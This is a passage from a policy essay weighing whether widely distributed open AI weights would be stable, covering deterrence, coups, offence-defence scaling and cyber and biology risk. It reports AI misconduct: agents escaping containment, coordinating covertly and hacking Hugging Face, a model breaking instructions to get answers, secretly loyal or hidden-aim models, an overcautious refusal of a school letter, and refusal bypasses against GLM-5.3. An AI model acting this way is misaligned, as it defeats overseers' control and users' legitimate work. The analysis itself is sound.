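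Anonymous holders of weights would lack most of what made these groups succeed. The lasting systems that Ostrom studied had rules about who could use the resource, but anyone may download K3. Fishers can see one another's boats, but holders can't see what others run at home, so they can't check promises made online. Even if the same person misuses a model for years, victims who never learn who it is can't retaliate or warn others. Expulsion wouldn't work well either, because a member banned from an online community would still have a copy of the weights. Ostrom also found that people who didn't know one another and couldn't communicate effectively often failed to cooperate.

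Most holders wouldn't be anonymous for most purposes, though. A hospital or hosting company that runs K3 has a name, an address and a reputation. The police can also trace a criminal by the money he stole or the poison he bought, even if they never see his model. People who can be identified in these ways have ordinary reasons to behave well. The reply to Hobbes is weakest for someone who hides successfully, or who expects to do so much harm in one attack that later punishment doesn't matter to him.

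### Three test cases

Nuclear deterrence between two states is self-enforcing if each could still destroy the other after a surprise attack, since neither then gains by striking first. It is less clearly resilient. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether the report was real. He judged it a false alarm. Hobbes would not have called this peace. He wrote that armed kings live "in the state and posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other, although he added that their subjects can still work and prosper. Whether more nuclear states would make the world safer is a separate dispute, but even between two states, deterrence relies on each government knowing whom to retaliate against, which it would not know if the attacker were an anonymous holder of open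 weights.

Many Swiss men keep an army rifle at home, and the country is peaceful. The arrangement looks self-enforcing and resilient, but control isn't democratized, because the army trains each soldier, issues the rifle to a named person, no longer supplies ammunition to keep with it, and holds the heavier weapons itself. The second part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) presents Switzerland, with its 26 largely autonomous cantons, as decentralization that rests on a hidden order. The Swiss case shows that wide possession of rifles, which can't kill a whole city, can be compatible with peace where strong institutions surround it, but not that possession creates the peace.

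Hammond contrasts Switzerland with Afghanistan, whose mountains and clan loyalties have made it hard to build a state. After the communist government fell in 1992, many armed groups fought over the country. No group would disarm alone, so the wide distribution of guns was self-enforcing, but the division of power among the groups was not. The Taliban took Kabul in 1996 and went on to control most of the country, even though the guns had not disappeared.

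### What a stable distribution of weights would require

The conditions below cover the distribution of power as well as of model copies, and they must keep holding as models improve. A world that met them with K3 might no longer meet them with a model that could design weapons. An arrangement that met them all would be durable, but not necessarily good.

To be self-enforcing, democratized control would need the following:

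- Holders can keep running their models even if a government or a few cloud companies would like to stop them.
- Developers gain enough from publishing strong weights that they continue to do so.
- The owners of the newest models and the most chips do not gain by overpowering everyone else or shutting them out, even if they act together.
- A holder who waits and defends does at least as well as one who attacks first. This depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to do harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it.
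- People who would harm others for gain expect to fail or to be caught often enough that it isn't worth trying, even when they act anonymously.

To be resilient, it would also need these:

- The rest of society can survive and repair the worst harm that one holder or a small group can do, including people whom no punishment would deter.
- After an attack or the release of a stronger model, defenders can close the weaknesses it reveals before others exploit them, although no developer can update every copy.
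- Courts, police forces and governments can deal with such shocks without collapsing, and without taking emergency powers that end wide possession.

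## The argument that widely held power checks itself

Mark Zuckerberg's essay for Meta argues that giving everyone AI would keep the peace. Because people want incompatible things, any single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so he thinks nobody can build one that is good to everybody. He would rather stop anyone from ruling, as democratic constitutions do by setting institutions against one another.

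His argument depends on four claims: people who hold concentrated power abuse it; nobody has an advantage when everyone has the same capability; defenders such as the police and the army will have more computing power than attackers; and each AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) serves its owner, so the agents of rival owners hold one another back. If all four were true, wide possession of AI might well sustain itself, since nobody could expect to gain by overturning it.

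### Cheap weapons and costly ones

The idea that freedom depends on who can afford the tools of power predates AI. George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), published ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He thought that tanks and bombers favoured governments, while rifles and grenades favoured the people. He partly credited the American and French revolutions to the flintlock musket, which almost any country could make. He wrote that every advance since the rifle had helped the state, and that the number of countries able to fight a great war had fallen from five in 1939 to three.

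AI fits both halves of this rule. Every battleship needs its own steel and labour, but a developer pays to train a model only once, and anyone can copy the file once the weights are published. Publishing therefore makes a costly weapon cheaper. Some models are still expensive to run, and few people could afford the chips for Kimi K3. Muse Glimmer runs on a home computer, but Orwell's rule is about the dominant weapon, and a small model would not protect its owner much against someone running thousands of copies of a better one.

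Orwell thought that if the atom bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the police state, or it might have "plunged us back into barbarism". He also doubted that a balance between great powers would help anyone else, because he thought the few countries with the bomb would most likely agree tacitly not to use it on one another and threaten only people who couldn't retaliate. Five AI companies or two governments could reach a similar understanding, which is a reason to want many more people to have AI, as Zuckerberg does.

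### What exclusive access makes possible

To support his claim about abuse, Zuckerberg appeals to history in general terms. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains in more detail how the abuse could happen in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. If AI systems could do all their jobs and obey one person, that person would no longer need to persuade anyone. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A plotter might therefore need to control only part of an automated army.

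Forethought expects access to the strongest systems to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and governments that merge projects for security could all reduce the number of developers. Within each developer, fewer people might be able to use the best model. Many researchers need it today, but if AI did the research, only a few executives or officials might still have access. They could then get help with hacking, weapons design and political strategy that nobody else could match. Forethought makes an argument close to Zuckerberg's: if everyone had those abilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because other people could keep it in check.

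The other danger is a secret loyalty. Suppose a chief executive orders his company's AI systems to train the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve its users. That generation trains its successor in the same way, and eventually the army buys one of the descendants. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though these models are crude and easy to expose. Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent model, but expects this to become easier once AI systems do most of the development.

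If a model is secretly loyal to its maker, giving it to a billion people increases the maker's power. Open weights help somewhat, because outsiders can study the model and the maker can't change their copies. But Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well, and most open-weight developers don't publish those in full.

Forethought recommends sharing some AI capabilities more widely than others. It would have several government bodies oversee military AI, give the strongest hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, and share strategic advice much more widely, with the public where possible and otherwise with auditors, employees and politicians from all parties. This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the danger of coups to argue for open weights. Once a dangerous capability has gone from one holder to fifty independent ones, the monopoly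 is over, and an increase to fifty million adds much less protection against a coup than that first step did. It also gives the capability to many more people who might misuse it.

A supporter of open weights could reply that the fifty may not stay independent. A government that approves the auditors can also replace them, and Forethought admits that a leader seeking power could remove many of its safeguards. Recovering millions of downloaded copies would be much harder. How far to go beyond a list of trusted holders therefore depends mainly on how much one trusts the people who write the list.

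### When equals can hurt each other

Zuckerberg illustrates his claim about equal capability with the example of a lawyer. Someone who had the only superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, cases would depend more on their merits than they do now, when one side can often afford much better help. He says the same about business and computer security.

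Simple arithmetic supports his argument. Economists often model a contest by setting each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total strength. If you have a strength of 10 and I have 1, you win 10 times out of 11. If I also get 10, our odds are even again, as they were when we both had 1.

But a court has a judge, rules of evidence and officers who enforce the verdict, so the loser usually only pays money. Without these, equal strength makes the odds fair but doesn't limit what the winner may do or how much the fight destroys, which was Hobbes's worry.

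Political scientists have argued about a real case of this, the spread of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), held that new nuclear states would probably behave cautiously, because even reckless leaders can see that an attack might lead to the destruction of their own cities. He didn't think rivals needed equal arsenals, because a country with a few bombs that would survive a surprise attack can deter a country with thousands. This suggests a more modest version of Zuckerberg's claim, in which people with small models don't have to match the largest users as long as they can always retaliate with serious harm.

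Scott Sagan answered Waltz in a book they wrote together in 1995. He pointed out that organisations, not abstract states, look after the weapons. Officers may want to strike before a rival is ready, they may leave their own forces exposed, and they make mistakes. His earlier book *The Limits of Safety* describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence of his base, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. The warning spread to other airfields. At one in Wisconsin, a badly wired alarm sounded the signal for war, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles before an officer stopped them.

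The long record of peace between nuclear powers supports Waltz, though Sagan can point to how much of it was luck. But even Waltz's argument offers little comfort about AI, because anonymous holders of weights are hard to deter. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so if one of them is hit by a nuclear missile, it has eight suspects, all with something to lose, and can usually see where the missile came from. A hospital attacked with an open-weight model might have thousands of suspects, including people who don't expect to survive or don't care whether they do. Waltz also thought that gradual spread was better than rapid spread, but thousands of people can download a new model on the day of its release.

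Zuckerberg could fairly reply that he expects attacks to fail because everyone's AI will be finding and repairing weaknesses, so he doesn't rely on retaliation. He admits that this may not work as well in biology, where he would limit the physical supply of dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

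*Superintelligence is a dragon*, a Platformer column about the essay, objects that the essayist never explains how to handle irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the objection is sound, because a society can learn from its first bad case only if that case is small enough to survive.

### A government stronger than its citizens

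Zuckerberg wants a balance of power that favours individuals over institutions. He also says that the defenders who restrain criminals "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". The most important of these defenders are the police and the armed forces, which are institutions that people may need protection from. If a prosecutor can run a thousand times as many copies of the superintelligent lawyer as the defendant can, the two are not equals in court.

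The two claims are compatible if the government is stronger than any gang but weaker than the public as a whole. Suppose ten million people each have one unit of computing power, the largest gang can assemble 10,000 units, and the government has 100,000. The government can easily defeat the gang, but if it turns on the public, 2% of the people acting together would have twice its strength.

The argument depends on people being able to combine in time and on their owning the computing power. Suppose that everyone's agent runs in a few companies' data centres, and only one person in a hundred also owns a machine that could do the same work. If the government orders the companies to cut off its opponents, the public is left with 100,000 units at home. Even if every owner resists, that only equals the government's own strength.

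Some of Zuckerberg's proposals would widen the government's lead. He wants AI companies to lend it technical staff and give it unfinished versions of new models, and he says it may need a period of advantage in using the most advanced systems. He intends early access to let officials repair critical infrastructure without delaying public releases, which is a good reason for it. But officials who could find weaknesses in the nation's infrastructure before anyone else could also exploit them. Forethought recommends that several independent parties monitor even defensive uses of such abilities, while Zuckerberg's essay proposes nothing as specific.

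Zuckerberg acknowledges that freedom and a capable government are in constant tension. A defender of his view could add that many populations today are free even though few could defeat their own army, because courts, elections and soldiers who might refuse to fire on civilians restrain democratic governments. That seems right, but then freedom would depend on those restraints as well as on who has AI. The reply would also be less reassuring if AI replaced the soldiers, because that would remove one of them.

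### Loyal agents and owners who stop deciding

Zuckerberg wants each agent to serve its user's goals rather than its maker's values, within the law and some safety limits. He complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised tests were unethical. He expects people to reject agents that work against them. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, the companies that make them will have solved the problem of making AI serve its user.

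That conclusion is too quick, because people often trust products that serve someone else, and the maker of a secretly loyal agent would design it to seem trustworthy. Agents may also co-operate with each other when they are supposed to be under control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, and according to Platformer they had coordinated through secret message boards. These agents all belonged to one company, so the incident doesn't show that rival owners' agents would co-operate.

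*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies and governments even if every agent is perfectly loyal. Suppose two grocery wholesalers use agents to recommend prices, which the owners approve each morning. One owner lets her agent change prices overnight and begins to win customers, so the other must do the same or lose business. Soon both agents are also choosing suppliers and hiring staff. Although each agent has done exactly what its owner asked, neither owner can take those decisions back without falling behind.

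Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen throughout society, because institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

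Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that the economy, culture and the state would correct one another. They answer that influence between them can just as easily do harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Even a helpful correction can create a new dependence. If the state shares out the profits of AI among people who have lost their wages, they still have an income, but the state gains a hold over them that it didn't have when their taxes funded it.

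Wide distribution could make this worse, because a company with ten thousand capable competitors often can't wait for its owner's approval the way a monopolist can. The competition that Zuckerberg relies on to keep agents in check would also push their owners to stop supervising them.

One reply is that shareholders have delegated most decisions to managers for generations, and many still receive their dividends. They can dismiss bad managers, and a loyal agent could warn its owner about bad decisions better than a human manager would. Delegation works as long as owners can tell when to worry. Zuckerberg also proposes that companies reserve most of their computing power for people's own goals, and he thinks personal agents may improve people's skills as fast as automation replaces them. Reserving computing power would help if it lasted, but a company under pressure from competitors would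 be tempted to sell it to whoever paid most.

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of this kind of scenario, finds that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a new law might interrupt it and give institutions time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible set of incentives but don't estimate how strong they are. Their argument shows that people could lose control even if everyone has a loyal agent, but not that they will.

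Someone would also have to keep the agents' makers from becoming too unequal. Zuckerberg says that competing interests "naturally" check one another. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is sympathetic to decentralisation, but in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) he worries that relying on many AI systems of similar strength to keep any one from dominating is unstable. Ethereum's developers had tried to prevent any one program from running more than half of the network. The leading program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it.

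### A copy, an account or a share of the chips

Even if widely held AI did check itself, people might need only a paid service, not the weights. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that they need the weights. Howard (2023) wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in response to proposals to license the development of the most powerful models. He compares a paid service to a small window into a model. People inside the company, he argues, can use the whole model to build the next one, so they pull further ahead of its customers.

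Howard also thinks such a concentration would not last. If full access gave a decisive advantage, everyone who cared about money or power would try to get it. Some would steal the weights or bribe or blackmail employees, and a large company or government could train its own model for around $100 million, by his rough estimate at the time. Licensing would then leave the strongest AI with big companies, states and criminals, while law-abiding members of the public would not have it.

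He would publish powerful models, trusting that most people would use them to create and protect. He compares this to the Enlightenment, when a few people dared to ask what would happen if everyone had an education and a vote. The comparison is weakest for votes, because other ballots almost always outweigh one foolish voter's, while one person with a sufficiently powerful model might do great harm before anyone else could respond.

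Meta would mostly give people accounts. An account would be enough for many everyday disputes, but it gives a customer little protection against the provider or anyone who can command the provider. Two neighbours who disagree about a fence could each get help from an AI lawyer without owning it. But if one of them sued Meta or the government, her opponent could have her AI lawyer switched off.

Zuckerberg says the most dangerous course would be for the leading AI companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Selling access avoids part of that danger, but Meta would still hold the weights of its best model. He agrees that he should not decide alone how to release such systems, and proposes that Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria and check each release against them. That would limit him somewhat, but he also describes Meta as founder-controlled, and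 its customers would have no vote.

The argument that defenders must stay ahead favours access through accounts, because a provider can look for criminals and cut them off. Open weights are better supported by the argument about abuse, since an abusive provider or government can't withdraw them so easily. Zuckerberg uses both arguments, so his essay does not clearly support either arrangement.

Giving everyone an account or the weights would not give everyone an equally good lawyer, because a landlord could usually afford more computing power than his tenant either way. Forethought likewise warns that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people hold most of the inference compute. The lawyer example is therefore also a reason to give each side some computing power.

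Open weights can still protect people who never download them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models could help prevent a top-down system in which the government can interfere with access to information and services. Open models also limit what a provider can do. If Meta raised its prices or turned its agents against their users, customers could move to a host running K3. This works only if the open model is nearly as good as the closed one and hosts are free to offer it.

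## Offence and defence when both sides have the same model

Zuckerberg claims in Meta's essay that computers would be more secure if everyone had equally capable AI. He assumes that AI helps people repair systems at least as much as it helps them break in. But an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to check for all of them, so giving both the same AI doesn't make them equal. Whether having the same AI protects anyone depends on what the attacker wants to harm and how quickly the defender can repair it.

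### What happens as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is the ratio of the cost of attack to the cost of defence. If an army needs $3 million of equipment to beat a country that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. Each kind of attack has its own balance, so a new technology can make invasion harder and burglary easier.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can also change when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion. A wall along half a border does little good because invaders can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would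 have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

They apply the same idea to software that contains a fixed number of hidden flaws, N. The attacker and the defender search for flaws separately, and each unit of effort finds one on average. Once the defender has found a flaw, it is harmless, even if the attacker has found it too. The attacker therefore gains only from flaws that the defender has missed, which are called zero days. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, and neither is more than N, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

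A × (N − D) ÷ N

A is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. The results below assume ten flaws and equal effort on both sides.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 of 10 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 of 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 of 10 | 1.6 |
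| 10 | 10 | none | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more effort on both sides mostly helps the attacker. When both put in a lot of effort, the defender finds nearly every flaw and the attacker has little left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A better AI model has the same effect as more effort, because each hour of searching finds more flaws. Steadily better open-weight models could therefore make computers less safe for a while and then safer, even if attackers and defenders always had the same model.

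Defence doesn't always catch up. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at every missile and each interceptor misses 10% of the time. If the enemy fires 100 missiles, 10 get through, and if both sides fire ten times as many, 100 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern appears when the defender can cover every point of attack and hold any point it has fully covered. They think a ship probably can't fill the sky with interceptors, so in that case more spending on both sides helps the attacker.

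Using the same model may help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each side finds flaws at random, but they suggest that the flaws found by automated tools may overlap more than those found by people. If two copies of a model always found the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who made the same effort as the defender would find no flaw the defender had missed, however great that effort was. Real copies won't match that closely, because their users give them different instructions and a model's answers vary between attempts.

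The result also depends on which side puts in more effort. An attacker who puts in 2 units of effort against a defender's 8 can expect 0.4 zero days, while one who puts in 8 against 2 can expect 6.4. Zuckerberg's argument relies on defenders having more computing power. This is reasonable for widely used software, because the defender in the model is everyone who wants the flaws fixed. A small hospital doesn't have to search its own operating system for flaws if the maker and thousands of others are already doing it.

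### From a known flaw to a repaired machine

In the formula, a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. But someone still has to confirm the flaw is real, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else, and install it on every machine that needs it. AI has sped up some of these steps much more than others.

Finding possible software flaws has become easy. In August 2026 Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, launched the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Z.ai says the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, about nine per project.

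Somebody has to check each possible flaw that a model finds. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, describes an experiment in which AI systems made programs crash 759 times. Only nine of those crashes led to a confirmed, previously unknown flaw. The other 750 may have been duplicates, harmless or already known, but a person or another program had to find that out. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and a better model will add to their work by producing more reports unless it also helps to sort them.

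Installing a repair can be the slowest step. A web browser usually updates itself within days, but a hospital scanner may need its manufacturer's approval and an afternoon out of use, and some cheap devices never receive updates at all. During the delay, attackers can learn from the repair's announcement that the flaw exists. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, April 2026) predicted that AI would shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase.

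An experiment at Anthropic makes that prediction more believable. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, and it built a working attack in eight hours. The work required 20 minutes of human attention, and the computing cost $20.40. An organisation that takes a month to install updates would be exposed to that kind of attack for most of the month.

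A small change to Garfinkel and Dafoe's example shows how much this delay matters. Suppose that defenders find flaws as before, but only half of the repairs reach users before an attack. At efforts of 2, 5, 8 and 10, the attacker can expect 1.8, 3.75, 4.8 and 5 usable flaws. The number never falls as effort increases, because even a defender who finds all ten flaws leaves five open on users' machines. Users could therefore be worse off when both sides have an excellent model than when neither side was searching very hard.

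Attackers also face delays after they find a flaw. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, discusses a test in which Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser that would let a malicious website take files from a visitor's computer. He points out that finding the flaw is only one stage of an attack, because attackers still have to get victims to visit the site. They also have to profit from the files and avoid arrest. But they need to succeed against only a few people who haven't updated Firefox, while defenders need nearly everyone to update.

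### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known AI attack of 2026 came from a closed model, and the victim defended itself with open ones. OpenAI had given a large group of agents hacking tasks. According to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, the agents broke out of their containment environment, hacked OpenAI's internal infrastructure, and eventually hacked Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. ChinaTalk says this happened while OpenAI was training the models, but METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, describes the exercise as an evaluation.

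METR reported in August that OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another. The agents found a way to share an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

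The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had sole control of the weights and could have switched the agents off at any time, but it didn't know it needed to. Keeping weights private therefore lets a company stop an attack by its own agents only if it notices the attack.

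In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle, the chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, says that Hugging Face used open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough. His account is second-hand, since he doesn't work for Hugging Face. Zuckerberg also cites the case, and says that open models helped to patch the vulnerabilities. If both are right, the incident is good evidence that a defender can need a model urgently and be unable to get one from the companies that sell the best.

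The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence that people are safe when both sides have the same model. Hugging Face did not have the model that attacked it, and the open models helped with repairs afterwards but did not prevent the break-in. Its staff also know more about running AI than the staff of almost any other potential victim. A town council with the same weights might not have known how to use them. OpenAI and its competitors could solve part of the problem by giving victims emergency access to their closed models, although victims would then depend on a quick decision by a company that might be responsible for the attack.

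### GLM-5.3 and the argument over it

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Anthropic had given defenders a longer head start with its hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April it offered the model only to trusted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The aim was to fix as much as possible before criminals had a similar model. AISI has found that open models trail closed ones in hacking by a few months, so defenders had about that long.

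On 29 September Anthropic's researchers announced that this time had run out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one set of tests, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. The newer Mythos 5 is still well ahead. By Z.ai's own figures, it completed 247 attack-building tasks in a six-hour test, and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

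Fasano and colleagues were more worried about the safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers could also alter GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals while keeping most of its abilities. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what criminals can do. They acknowledged that defenders can benefit from the same abilities, but did not estimate which side gains more.

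Anthropic considers GLM-5.3 unusually capable at hacking, but it sells a competing product, as *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) notes. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI doesn't sell models, although it belongs to a government that competes with China. The security firm Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at attacks with several stages, as *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported. In separate tests the model broke its instructions to get answers, so a criminal couldn't fully rely on it.

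Ahmed also doubts that many criminals could run it, because it needs a lot of computing power. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion weights. At one byte each, with the usual allowance for working memory, they would fit on three H200 cards, compared with 14 for Kimi K3. Three would cost about $96,000 at the same prices. An amateur couldn't easily afford that, but a gang that earns millions from ransoms could, and anyone can rent cards by the hour. The $20 attack with the smaller version weakens the objection further. Computing power would be a bigger obstacle for someone who wanted to attack thousands of organisations at once.

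Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's defence that small security teams and open-source developers need these tools, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control them. This argument is convincing for the first step, finding flaws, where more searchers clearly help. It is less convincing for the later steps, because a small team with a powerful model may learn about fifty flaws in a week and have time to repair only five.

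Some people support open models for reasons other than security. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Someone who agrees with her could accept all of Anthropic's assessment and still think the extra crime is worth tolerating.

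Lambert made the boldest reply. A few weeks after the assessment, he recalled writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. When he first wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden leap.

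Security people then saw a rush of serious flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, which they called "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained. Lambert largely stood by his view, but he admitted he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The surge does not settle the matter. One would expect a steep rise in disclosures in the middle rows of the table, but also if the defenders were winning, because a disclosed flaw is often one that a defender has found and is repairing.

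Few publicly known attacks clearly used an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware, sent to government officials, that used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write its commands. CERT-UA attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state group. The attackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut them off, so they didn't use the main advantage that open weights offer criminals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that much of the AI-made malware in circulation was poor.

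These cases may understate the problem. A victim can seldom tell which model an attacker used, and nobody keeps a record of what a private copy does. If attackers are careful, even very damaging attacks will leave investigators few traces of the open models used. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence that GLM-5.3 did not cause an immediate catastrophe, but it is poor evidence about how much ordinary crime the model has made easier.

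If attackers and defenders have the same model, defenders will probably gain more in the end for browsers, phones and other software that many people examine and that updates itself. This conclusion rests mostly on Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning, since no one has yet measured the net effect of an open model on attacks. It also depends on developers fixing old flaws faster than they add new ones, which is uncertain while AI writes so much new code. Having the same model offers defenders much less protection for old industrial equipment, cheap routers and hospital devices that owners rarely update. One can be fairly confident of this because even if a model writes a repair in a minute, someone still has to install it, which may mean taking a hospital scanner out of use.

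### Biology

Nobody can protect a billion people from a new virus overnight. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that capable models might let someone "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials", while defence would take several years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines.

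Moderna settled the design of its covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The American regulator authorised it in December, after trials on tens of thousands of people, and billions of people waited until 2021 or later for any vaccine. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little of that time. The same model could save much more time for someone who lacks only the knowledge to make a weapon, so it might help attackers more than defenders.

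Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why such attacks may not follow the pattern in the table. A software developer who learns of a flaw can often repair it the same day, but learning of a dangerous virus doesn't make anyone immune to it. A defender also can't prepare a separate vaccine for every virus someone might make. Even if both sides spent ten times as much on AI, the defender might never close all the gaps.

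Zuckerberg would restrict dangerous materials because he expects that to be easier than controlling the spread of knowledge. He also suggests that biological attacks have been rare partly because, unlike hacking, they aren't profitable. The lack of profit may deter ordinary criminals, but not someone who wants to kill for its own sake.

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree most directly about materials. If Amodei is right that an attacker could use widely available materials, restrictions would have to cover things that hospitals, universities and breweries buy every day. If some steps still need unusual supplies, Zuckerberg's plan could work even if everyone had the weights. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. These checks do not depend on who controls the AI, but they fail if even one careless supplier will fill the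 order. Neither man gives evidence about how many careless suppliers there are or how much an attacker could do without them.

Laboratory work is also hard to learn from written instructions, and there is better evidence for this obstacle. In a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together represented the main steps of work on a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

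Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial doesn't show that AI made people worse at the work. By a rough calculation, the true effect could range from nine percentage points worse to six points better, and a six-point improvement would nearly double the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though those differences could also be due to chance. The trial does make it unlikely that the models of the time could turn most novices into competent virologists.

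The participants used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. Newer models may be better at explaining mistakes or at judging from a photograph what has gone wrong in a dish. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only particular knowledge. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Meanwhile, open-weight models have become more capable, and CAISI found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. Getting answers to such questions doesn't give someone a weapon, but the result gives little reason to expect that refusals will make up for weak physical controls.

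It is therefore uncertain how close any model is to making a biological attack easy, though the one good trial suggests that in 2025 models were not very close to doing so for novices. It is much clearer that giving everyone the same model would be poor protection if such attacks did become easy. The broadest protection would come from defences that work against many diseases at once, such as cleaner indoor air, stores of good masks and regular testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses. AI could help to design these defences, but governments and building owners would have to pay for them and put them in place before an attack, which could take years.

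## The argument from a few destructive users

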